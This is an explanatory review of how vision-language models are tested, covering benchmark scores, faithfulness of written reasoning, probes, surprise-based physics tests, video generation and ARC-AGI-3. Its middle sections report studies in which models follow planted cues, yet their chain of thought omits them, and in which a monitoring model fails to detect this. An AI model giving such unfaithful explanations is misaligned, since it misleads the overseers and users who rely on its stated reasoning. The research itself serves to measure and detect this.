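Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reruns the VIALS questions and gives every model code and image tools. Each model tries each of the 161 tasks three times and gets credit for a task only if it is right every time. As of November 6, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63%, Claude Opus 5.5 with 61%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 59%.

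Similar scores can come from very different methods. One task shows a gel, an image in which proteins appear as spots at heights that depend on their weight, and asks for the weight range of spot 22. The correct answer is 40–50 kilodaltons (a unit of protein weight). GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the reference marks along the side, located both the label "22" and the faint spot, and calculated the weight at each position. The label was at about 53 kilodaltons, outside the correct range, but the spot was at about 48.7, so Sonnet also answered correctly.

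Grok 4.7 looked at 20 versions of the image, with grids and guide lines drawn on them, and answered 50–70. It seems to have used the position of the printed label instead of the position of the spot. The extra views didn't help because it was looking at the wrong thing, and this mistake would be hard to classify as either a failure to see or a failure to reason.

Giving a model three attempts at each task also shows whether it is unreliable, which a single attempt cannot show. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was right all three times on only 45%. A model that solves a task once can probably see and reason well enough for that task, unless it was lucky, so its failures on other attempts are due to unreliability.

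Artificial Analysis also looks at how models without native vision, which cannot take in images directly, interpret these pictures. Such a model can write a program that opens the image file, finds the dark patches, and prints their positions as numbers. It can then compare the numbers with the scale at the side of the gel. A right answer reached this way is not evidence that the model can see, because the program located the patches. The model may still have reasoned soundly about the evidence, and the method is good enough for a laboratory that wants the weight of a protein.

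A model with native vision can work in the same way, so its score alone doesn't show how much it relied on its own vision. Testers who want to know what a model can see should report its scores both from a single look and with tools, and use the same tools for every model they compare.

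## Does a model's written explanation show how it reached the answer?

A right answer doesn't show how a model reached it, so testers often ask for an explanation too. Some models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Others answer first and explain when asked. A model shown the diner with two plates might write that the second plate is for a guest, but it could have said "yes" out of habit and then written a reason to match.

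### Choosing a reason as well as an answer

Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), the source of the rope question above, was an early large test that scored models on their reasons. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) describes its 290,000 questions about film scenes. One question is why a person in a restaurant is pointing at someone else at the table. The answer is that the person is showing the server who ordered the pancakes.

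In the Visual Commonsense Reasoning benchmark, a model first picks one of four answers to a question about an image. It is then shown the correct answer and picks one of four reasons for it. It earns credit only if both choices are right, which would happen 6.25% of the time by guessing. Each correct answer also serves as a wrong option for exactly three other questions, to keep its wording from giving it away. The language model BERT chose the correct answer 27.7% of the time when it saw only the options, close to the 25% expected by chance.

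| Who answered | Answer | Reason, given the right answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, without the image | 53.9% | 64.5% | 35.0% |
| R2C, a model built for the test, with the image | 65.1% | 67.3% | 44.0% |
| People | 91.0% | 93.0% | 85.0% |

Asking for a reason made lucky answers rarer, but it was a weak test of vision. The text-only model BERT picked the right reason nearly as often as R2C, probably because a good reason tends to fit the wording of the answer. Researchers could also train separate models to choose answers and reasons, so the model that picked the reason might not have chosen the answer. Even a model that did both might recognise a good reason without having used it to reach the answer.

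### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it sounds reasonable, and faithful if it states what actually produced the answer. If a model says "yes" to every question about guests but gives the second plate as its reason, its explanation is plausible but unfaithful. If another model writes that it always says "yes" when it counts two plates, its explanation may be faithful, and a tester would learn more from it, even though the method is a shortcut.

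Researchers can test an explanation's plausibility by asking people whether it convinces them, but to test its faithfulness they have to change the input and see whether the answer changes. They can remove the second plate, which should change the answer unless something else in the picture, such as a second glass, still supports it. They can also add an irrelevant cue, such as a mark next to a wrong option. If the cue changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention the mark, the explanation has left out part of the cause.

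Whether an explanation shows how the model reached its answer matters most when somebody will act on the explanation. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) test this with questions about chest X-rays, where a doctor might trust a diagnosis because the reasoning reads well.

### Editing the evidence that a model cites

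Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, automated the first kind of test:

1. The model answers a question about an image and then explains its answer.
2. A language model lists the visible things that the explanation cites.
3. An image editor changes one of them, and a program checks that the rest of the picture has stayed nearly the same.
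4. The model answers and explains again, and a model judge decides whether both the new answer and the new explanation fit the edited image.

In one case, a model identified a racket by its strings. After the strings in the image were replaced with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings. Across 300 image-question pairs about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of six models, at 0.60 out of 1. The others scored between 0.44 and 0.57.

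A low score doesn't always mean that the explanation was unfaithful, because a model may rely on the strings but fail to notice that they are gone. In a small side experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B counted wheel axles correctly only half as often on edited pictures as on the originals. Ding and colleagues say that a pass shows only that the test found no inconsistency. Scores also depend on the models used to run the test. Gemini's fell from 0.60 to 0.54 when GPT-5.2 replaced a Qwen model as the judge and the extractor of cited evidence.

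### Cues that the reasoning leaves out

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used the second kind of test. They added cues to questions about which of two objects was closer to the camera. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint or asterisks around an option, and others were in the image, such as a thicker box around one object. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason mentioned the cues far more often than other models, but even they mentioned image cues less often than text cues and hardly ever mentioned the thicker box.

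The researchers also tested cues that occur naturally in photographs. The twelve models had to say whether a bird was a water bird or a land bird, and whether a celebrity had blond hair. Water birds usually appear near water, and most of the blond celebrities are women. In their reasoning, the models cited the background as a reason for 41% to 94% of the bird answers, and gender for 0% or 1% of the hair answers.

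Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when it seems reasonable to rely on it. Another explanation is that gender influenced the answers less than the background did. Accuracy on birds was 7 to 64 points lower when the background was misleading, while accuracy on hair was at most 10 points lower when gender was misleading. But this can't fully explain the difference, because Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 7 points on birds and 5 on hair, yet its explanations cited the background 70% of the time and never cited gender.

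A model can mention a cue and still follow it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colours of polygons and added cues that pointed to a wrong option. The table covers 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without a cue.

| Cue | Chose the wrong option it pointed to | Did so without mentioning any cue |
|---|---|---|
| Marks in the image | 44 (88%) | 40 (80%) |
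| Marks in the image and a misleading sentence | 49 (98%) | 6 (12%) |

A tester who looked only at the last column would think the model had improved, although it made more mistakes. Even with both cues, 41 of the 49 wrong answers came with explanations that didn't mention the marks. On 40 of these scenes, asking the model to list its evidence and mention any cues cut the silent mistakes from six to none, but the total number of mistakes stayed at 39.

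Newer commercial models varied a lot in how often they followed misleading cues and whether they mentioned them. On two-option questions about art style and visual similarity, GPT-6-Luna followed the cues on 19 of 22 questions and never mentioned them. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed them on 19 of 21 and mentioned them in 15 of those cases. On questions about recoloured photographs, GPT-6-Luna never followed the cues, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so on 2 of 49 questions. The groups are too small to rank the models, but they show that recent models can still follow misleading cues without mentioning them.

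A second model that reads the reasoning may not detect what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) gave models maths problems contained entirely in an image, then added a sentence such as "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is B." Another VLM read the reasoning. When told to look for a hint, this second VLM could often detect the hint's influence on models trained to reason. In practice, though, the reader isn't told which cue to look for. When the researchers asked only whether a model had relied on the text or the image, the second VLM did worse on those models, because their long reasoning made the hinted answer seem to come from the diagram.

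### "Let me check the image again"

Models often write that they are checking the image again. To test whether they do, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, let a model reason about one image, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and replaced the image with a similar one that had a different answer. The model then continued from its earlier reasoning with the new image.

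One study used 800 pairs of images and 15 open models. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it was given only the second image, but 34.1% after the first image was swapped for the second. Models trained for long reasoning did worse than their ordinary versions. The swap lowered Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking's accuracy by 48.3 points and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct's by 17.9. When the user asked the model to check the image in a new message, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking's accuracy recovered to 85.4%, so it could detect the difference.

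The researchers themselves wrote the sentence about checking the image. Images don't normally change in the middle of an answer, so a model that relies on its earlier notes would usually lose little accuracy. But if the model misread the image the first time, the "check" would probably miss the error too, so the sentence is poor evidence that the model looked again.

The written steps may also follow a decision the model has already made. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues measured the probability that models gave each answer option after every step. The models often favoured their final answer before the first step or within the first few. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, ordinary models scored about as well on the maths test MathVerse as with the full reasoning. Models trained to reason scored higher the more of their reasoning they kept, so the later steps helped them.

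Even when a piece of reasoning changes the answer, the argument in it may not be the cause. Rahimiakbar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues and placed different texts before its final answer:

| Text placed before the final answer | Right answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning, written with the cues present | 3 |
| Its own reasoning, written without the cues | 30 |
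| Only the answer it had given without the cues | 38 |
| Its reasoning without the cues, with the answer removed | 1 |

The answer alone worked better than the reasoning that contained it. The last row is weaker evidence because the text left after the researchers removed the answer was mostly general remarks about how to solve such questions.

Other experiments that alter the reasoning steps have had mixed results. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested models that include visual material in their reasoning and found that corrupting this material left accuracy almost unchanged. They attribute this to training that rewards a model for including such material whether or not it is correct. But *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* reports that misleading captions or incorrect reasoning substantially reduced robustness.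 Incorrect text may therefore mislead a model more than incorrect images do.

### Two ways to answer without the image

The Stanford study of mirages showed that models can describe images they never received. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue that this behaviour covers two failures. In the first, which they call textual bias, the model works out an answer from the words alone. In the second, the spurious image, it forms a false picture internally and answers as if it had seen it.

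The researchers looked for signs of mirage behaviour in models that did have the image. They labelled a reply mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and not mirage-like if removing the image made it say it couldn't answer or was unsure. They then had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. For some questions, one wording led to a mirage-like reply and another didn't, although the image and meaning were the same. The researchers trained probes on the model's internal states for these pairs and, for comparison, a simple classifier on the words of the replies. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

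| Test | Ovis2.5-2B, probe | Ovis2.5-2B, words only | Qwen3-VL-32B, probe | Qwen3-VL-32B, words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (medical scans) | 75% | 62% | 72% | 59% |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 65% | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| MedXpertQA (medical exams) | 68% | 67% | 57% | 45% |

The probes always did better than the written explanations, though sometimes by a tiny margin. A different probe, which used the change in internal states when the image was added, scored 96% or more on VQA-RAD. That score is less impressive because the labels also came from comparing replies with and without the image.

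The labels are also uncertain. If a model answers that a scan shows no pneumonia both with and without the image, it may still have used the image properly when it was given one. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are a rule of thumb.

Their case for two failures rests on VQA-RAD, where the probes worked best. GPT-5-mini judged that a person would need the image for 98% of the mirage-like examples there, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. The researchers also measured how much the question's text helped Ovis2.5-2B:

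PHI = log P(right answer | the question) − log P(right answer | "What is the answer?")

The Prior Harnessing Index (PHI) averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the question made the right answer less likely. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that the model had too little text to work from and must have relied on an imagined scan.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but a model could also answer "no" to most questions about disease without imagining anything. PHI measures whether the text leads to the right answer, and that habit can lead to a wrong one. The probes also didn't improve when the researchers trained them only on the MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA questions that seemed to need the image. The researchers say that confirming the distinction would require changing the internal states and seeing whether the answers change. If the distinction is real, rewriting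 questions to remove textual clues would fix only one of the two failures.

### Can explanation tools recognise a shortcut?

Researchers can use software to estimate which parts of the input affected a model's answer, rather than rely on the model's written explanation. Some of these tools draw a heatmap over the image, and others give a single number for how much the answer depended on combining image and text. The estimates are hard to check because nobody knows how the model actually reached its answer.

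*GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the same network to work in different ways. The images are grids of coloured shapes, with questions such as how many red squares are left of the blue circle. In one training set, every red square is left of the circle, so a network can count red squares and ignore their positions. The other set also has red squares that are not left of the circle, so this shortcut fails. The network trained on the first set scored 100% on that kind of image but 49% on the other, and 8% on one group of questions with two reference objects.

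A good explanation tool should produce clearly different results for the network that used positions and the one that took the shortcut. With MultiViz, about 44% of the heatmap fell on the relevant objects for both networks. With MultiSHAP, the share was 62% for the network that used positions and 69% for the shortcut network. That result may be partly justified, because the shortcut network does look at the red squares. EMAP, which gives a single number, attributed about 60% of the shortcut network's predictive power to combining image and text, even on images where the shortcut failed.

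This network answers questions without explaining itself, but the same design would work well for testing written explanations. If a VLM trained on the shortcut wrote that it had checked which squares were left of the circle, testers would know that this was false.

### When grading the steps helps

In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) split a model's reasoning into steps that describe the image and steps that draw conclusions, then use VLMs to check whether the descriptions match the image. This identifies cases where a model gives the right answer but describes something that isn't in the image. The researchers call this match visual faithfulness, but a step can describe the image accurately without having led to the answer. When they had models rewrite the false descriptions, the accuracy of the final answers stayed about the same, which suggests that many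 of those descriptions hadn't determined the answer.

Grading the written steps can still make a right answer much stronger evidence of reasoning. Suppose, as before, that a model that reasons is right 90% of the time and a model that uses shortcuts is right 70% of the time, so a right answer multiplies the odds that a model reasons by about 1.3. Suppose also that the written steps match the image in 90% of the reasoning model's right answers and 30% of the shortcut model's. A right answer with steps that match the image then multiplies the odds by (0.9 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.3), or about 3.9.

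Grading a model's steps gains nothing if a model that uses shortcuts passes as often as one that reasons from the image. This can happen when the judge sees only text, since a model can write plausible steps without the image. GPT-5, for example, wrote a fluent X-ray report without an X-ray. Social Genome's annotated reasoning lets testers compare a model's steps with people's, but this comparison has the same weakness if the usual reasons are easy to guess. Testers can measure the problem by also grading the steps a model writes when it has no image. If those steps pass nearly as often as the ones it writes with the image, grading the reasoning adds almost nothing to grading the answer.

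## How does asking questions compare with other ways of testing the same abilities?

A model's written reasoning is unreliable evidence of how it reached an answer, so some researchers use tests that don't depend on its words. They measure how badly a model predicts an impossible event, train classifiers on its internal states, examine the videos it generates, or observe how it acts. These methods avoid some weaknesses of question answering, but they have their own confounds, which are factors other than the tested ability that affect the score.

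### What the question format does well and badly

Testers can use the same format to ask about anything that words can describe, including whether a tower will fall, why a road is wet, and which toy Leo's mother thinks he wants. None of the other tests in this section measures how a model interprets somebody's beliefs. People can answer the same questions. Testers need only a model's replies, so they can test commercial models whose internals are secret. Asking questions is also cheap, and in *WorldBench*, Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026) spent about $25 asking a group of VLMs 181 questions about short videos.

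The first weakness of asking questions is that the model has to answer in language, so it can have the relevant information and still answer wrongly. Ballout and colleagues found that probes could distinguish possible from impossible videos, but the models could not do so in their answers.

The second limitation is that the model can only watch. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) describes an old objection to learning from video alone. According to this objection, a system that never acts can't see what its actions would change, so it struggles to tell causes from correlations. Questions about a picture have the same limitation. Someone who could switch the lights in CausalVLBench on and off could find out which controls which, but a model is given only a picture.

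The third weakness is that a one-word answer doesn't show how the model reached it. A model that says a ball will reach the box may have worked out the right path, or a wrong path that happens to end at the box. Asking for numbers helps a little. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) did this with more than 3,300 video-text items and found that VLMs relied more on memorised knowledge than on the video.

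### Surprise at impossible events

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests models much as psychologists test babies, who stare longer at impossible events. Its 1,416 simulated videos cover four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along unbroken paths, and don't pass through one another.

Each scene has four videos. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way, and either carries on straight or changes course. Carrying on straight is possible only without the brick, and changing course is possible only with it. A model that always labels straight paths possible and changes of course impossible therefore gets half of the videos right.

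For a model that predicts video, the test works like this:

1. The model sees the first frames of a short stretch of video and predicts the next ones, either as pixels or as its own internal description of them.
2. The tester compares the prediction with what the video really shows. The size of the error is the model's "surprise".
3. The tester repeats this for the matching video and subtracts:

surprise score = error on the impossible video − error on the possible video

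A positive score counts as correct, so chance is 50%. Bordes and colleagues tested VLMs on the same videos by asking whether each one was plausible.

| Who was tested | Method | IntPhys (older, simpler videos) | IntPhys 2, held-out videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Surprise | 98.3% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Surprise | 87.2% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Question | 56.4% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Question | 55.8% | 52.1% |
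| People | Rating each video | – | 92.4% |

The two methods agree on IntPhys 2, where all these models from 2025 or earlier score close to chance. With 344 held-out videos, the margin of error is at least 5 percentage points, so even a score of 56% may be luck. On the older videos the methods disagree sharply, but they tested different models. V-JEPA has no language component and can't answer questions, and the testers had no prediction errors for Gemini. Gemini may have lacked knowledge of the physics, or it may have had that knowledge and failed to use it in its answers.

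The surprise test is also easier in one respect, because it compares two nearly identical videos, while people and VLMs judged one video at a time. The predictive models scored closer to chance when they also had to judge one video at a time. However, the VLMs' scores depended on the wording of the question, and most VLMs did worse when given more frames.

Surprise can also be in the wrong place. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each impossible event became visible, then measured surprise only there. They tested a small V-JEPA model, trained on video from cameras worn by infants and young children, on 150 pairs of videos:

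| | Right at the violation | Wrong at the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Right over the whole video | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong over the whole video | 24 | 60 |

The usual method would count the model as correct on 66 pairs. In 19 of those, the model's surprise was no higher at the violation itself, and the difference came from elsewhere in the video. These results are from early in training, when the model was right less than half the time by either measure. By the end of training, the two measures agreed on about 89% of the pairs. But a similar model trained on another set of children's recordings scored about 80% on one principle when surprise was measured over the whole video and 54% when it was measured at the violation.

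Averaging surprise over a whole video can also hide how small the differences are. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reports that surprise rose and fell in nearly the same way for the possible and impossible videos it examined, so noise could easily determine which had the higher average.

A surprise test can show the moment when a model's expectations fail, and it works on models that have never learned language. But it needs carefully matched videos and access to the model's predictions. It also can't show the model's explanation of what went wrong, whereas question answering at least lets testers ask for one.

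### Classifiers trained on internal states

Probes go further than surprise tests because they can detect information that affects neither a model's answers nor its predictions. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* left several video models unchanged and trained classifiers on their internal states to judge whether a clip was physically possible. It used 151 IntPhys 2 scenes for training, another 51 to choose the settings, and a further 51 for testing.

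A scene counted as correct only if the classifier rated both possible clips above both impossible ones. There are six ways to pick two clips out of four, so a random ranking succeeds in about 17% of scenes. The best model, VideoMAE, scored 73.9%.

On IntPhys 2, the largest version of VideoMAE-v2 reached 53.8% accuracy on pairs of videos when judged by its surprise scores, while a classifier trained on its internal states judged 72.5% of single clips correctly. Chance is 50% for both. The internal states evidently contained information about which clips were possible that the model's prediction errors hardly reflected. VideoMAE-v2 was trained to fill in missing parts of videos rather than predict the future, so the surprise test probably underrated it.

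Scores depend heavily on the type of classifier. On an adapted part of Minimal Video Pairs, where chance is 25%, the simplest classifiers got both videos right in 36% to 50% of pairs, while classifiers that could compare different moments of a clip did so in 83% to 95%. These more powerful classifiers might learn the task themselves instead of detecting information already in the model, so the researchers retrained them with scrambled labels. Their scores fell to between 9% and 17%, which shows that they couldn't succeed without a real link between the clips and the labels.

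Shuffling the frames lowered the powerful classifiers' scores on Minimal Video Pairs by 14 to 49 points, so the order of events mattered there. The classifier for V-JEPA 2.1 scored the same on IntPhys 2 with shuffled frames, so it didn't need the order of events, even though that test is about whether events can follow one another.

V-JEPA 2's scores on Minimal Video Pairs don't allow a fair comparison between probes and questions. The model scored 94.4% when probed with a classifier and 44.5% when its developers attached a language model and asked it questions. The classifier judged only whether clips were plausible, on about a fifth of the original items, after training on 2,965 pairs of the same kinds, while the questions covered the whole test. The 50-point gap therefore can't be attributed to language. A fair comparison would ask the model questions about the same pairs the classifier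 judged.

Two probing studies of IntPhys 2 also reached different results. Ballout and colleagues' classifiers did no better than chance on the VLMs they tested, while the other study's newer classifiers extracted plenty of information from video models. The studies used different models and different classifiers, so a failed probe shows only that a particular classifier did not extract the information from a particular model.

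Probes are good at showing that a model had the information it needed even though it answered wrongly, but they require access to the model's internal states and labelled examples of whatever the tester is looking for. Asking questions requires neither, and a right answer shows that the model can use the information it has, whatever method it uses.

### Judging the videos a model generates

A model that generates video can predict what happens next without describing it in words. *WorldBench* gives such a model the opening of a video and has it generate the rest. Each scene tests one thing, such as whether a ball that rolls behind a block comes out on the other side. A program tracks the objects in the generated video and measures how well they overlap with their true positions in every frame.

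Fifty people also rated the generated videos. Their ratings of how good the motion was had a correlation of 0.85 with the overlap scores.

The second half of the test measures physical constants. To find the strength of gravity in a generated video, Upadhyay and colleagues:

1. film a falling object in front of a checkerboard, whose known size gives the scale, and keep the object at a fixed distance from the camera
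2. let the model continue the video from its opening frames
3. track the object's position in each generated frame
4. fit a curve to the positions and read off the acceleration.

On the real footage, the method gives 9.78 metres per second squared for dropped objects, against a true value of 9.81. The table shows averages and spreads for three versions of Cosmos, a video model Nvidia designed to simulate the physical world.

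| | Filmed drops | Filmed throws | Simulated drops | Simulated throws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real footage | 9.8 ± 0.4 | 9.9 ± 0.4 | – | – |
| Cosmos-2 (2 billion parameters) | 8.9 ± 4.8 | 8.2 ± 3.8 | 4.3 ± 5.1 | 13.2 ± 4.3 |
| Cosmos-2 (14 billion parameters) | 8.4 ± 3.5 | 9.1 ± 4.2 | 4.2 ± 6.7 | 2.9 ± 3.0 |
| Cosmos-2.5 (2 billion parameters) | 4.8 ± 4.5 | 5.4 ± 2.8 | 10.5 ± 3.9 | 12.5 ± 3.3 |

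The objects usually followed a realistic path, straight down or along an arc, but at the wrong rate. The rate varied so much that even a good average means little, because the same object could fall quickly in one video and slowly in the next. Both versions of Cosmos-2 came close to the true value for gravity on filmed drops but got less than half of it on simulated ones. These results don't support Upadhyay and colleagues' claim that models did about equally well on filmed and simulated scenes.

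Asking questions would probably miss the failure of a model that generates videos in which objects fall at the wrong rate. A VLM asked how fast objects fall can answer 9.8 m/s² from memory, whereas the acceleration in a generated video can be measured from the motion it shows.

The confounds mostly come from how well a model draws and how much information it gets. A model may expect the right outcome but render it badly, and the tracking program may lose an object that changes shape. Some generators start from a single picture, which can't show how fast anything is moving, and several of these produced gravity close to zero. A scene can also usually continue in more than one physically possible way. To account for this, Motamed and colleagues filmed each of their 66 real scenes twice and set a perfect score at the level of agreement between the two takes. The best of eight older models scored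 29.5%, and a model's score was unrelated to how realistic its videos looked. Other tests use VLMs to judge generated videos, but Motamed and colleagues decided against this because VLMs weren't sensitive enough to broken physics.

*WorldBench* allows a rough comparison with question answering, because its 181 questions are about its own scenes and the VLMs saw the same nine opening frames as Cosmos. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with 50.3%. The questions have two to four options, and Upadhyay and colleagues describe the models' results as only slightly better than chance. Both kinds of model therefore showed a weak grasp of physics, but their weaker areas differed. All ten VLMs did better on how objects move than on hidden objects, while all five Cosmos models got better overlap on the simulated scenes with hidden objects. This difference may come more from the scoring than from the models,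 since overlap is harder to achieve when objects move fast, and a two-option question is easier than a four-option one.

### Acting instead of answering

Interactive tests let a model act as well as watch. In PHYRE, a set of physics puzzles from 2019, the player places a red ball in a drawing so that, once the simulation runs, a green object ends up touching a blue surface. PHYRE therefore tests whether a model can use its predictions to reach a goal, while *WorldBench* tests the predictions themselves. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* reports that a standard learning program scored 77% on new puzzles built from familiar templates but 37% on puzzles built from unfamiliar ones. Programs score higher when they succeed in fewer attempts, and a score below 50% means that the program needed more than ten attempts on average. Trial and error is a confound, because a player with enough attempts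 can solve a puzzle without understanding it.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of 135 turn-based games on a grid. The player gets neither instructions nor a goal, and has to work out by experimenting what the objects do and what counts as winning (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). This tests exploration and goal-setting, which a question about a fixed picture can't test because the question supplies the goal.

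ARC-AGI-3's scoring limits trial and error by comparing the number of actions a player takes with the number that people needed. Without this comparison, a program could search blindly. In a preview of the test, the number of actions only broke ties, and the time limits allowed up to 96,000 steps in a single game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025).

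Scores rose quickly. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports them for two setups:

| 2026 | Best model | Standard setup | Setup with the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models at launch | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model's scores in two setups. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The memory setup also keeps its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations. The model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup, depending on its reasoning effort, but at least 96.7% at every effort level in the memory setup. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the same pattern for GPT-6.2 Astra, which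 reached 100% only in the memory setup.

This makes the low scores of early 2026 hard to interpret. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed a threefold improvement in GPT-5.6 to the memory features alone. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check its predictions against what happened, and plan with it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% this way and 13.3% in the standard setup. Part of the gain came from rerunning low-scoring games at a higher reasoning effort and keeping the better result. But the reruns are unlikely to explain an 82-point gain, so much of the original failure seems to have come from the test conditions and not from an inability to learn the games.

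ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two people solved each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. The baseline for efficiency is the median number of actions among people who completed a level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. With its memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of the levels.

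ARC-AGI-3 is a poor test of vision, however. Models receive the screen as a 64 × 64 grid of colour numbers, so they never have to make out an object in a photograph or judge how far away it is. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on the questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* and 99.9% on these games. The two results are consistent, because the games skip the visual step where many of the answers about photographs seem to have gone wrong. The games also follow fixed rules and have definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

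Interactive tests are also expensive. GPT-6 Astra's best run in the standard setup cost $26,098, about a thousand times what *WorldBench* spent on its questions. A cheaper way to measure many of the abilities that VQA tests cover would be to let a model choose one experiment before it answers, such as switching off a particular light.
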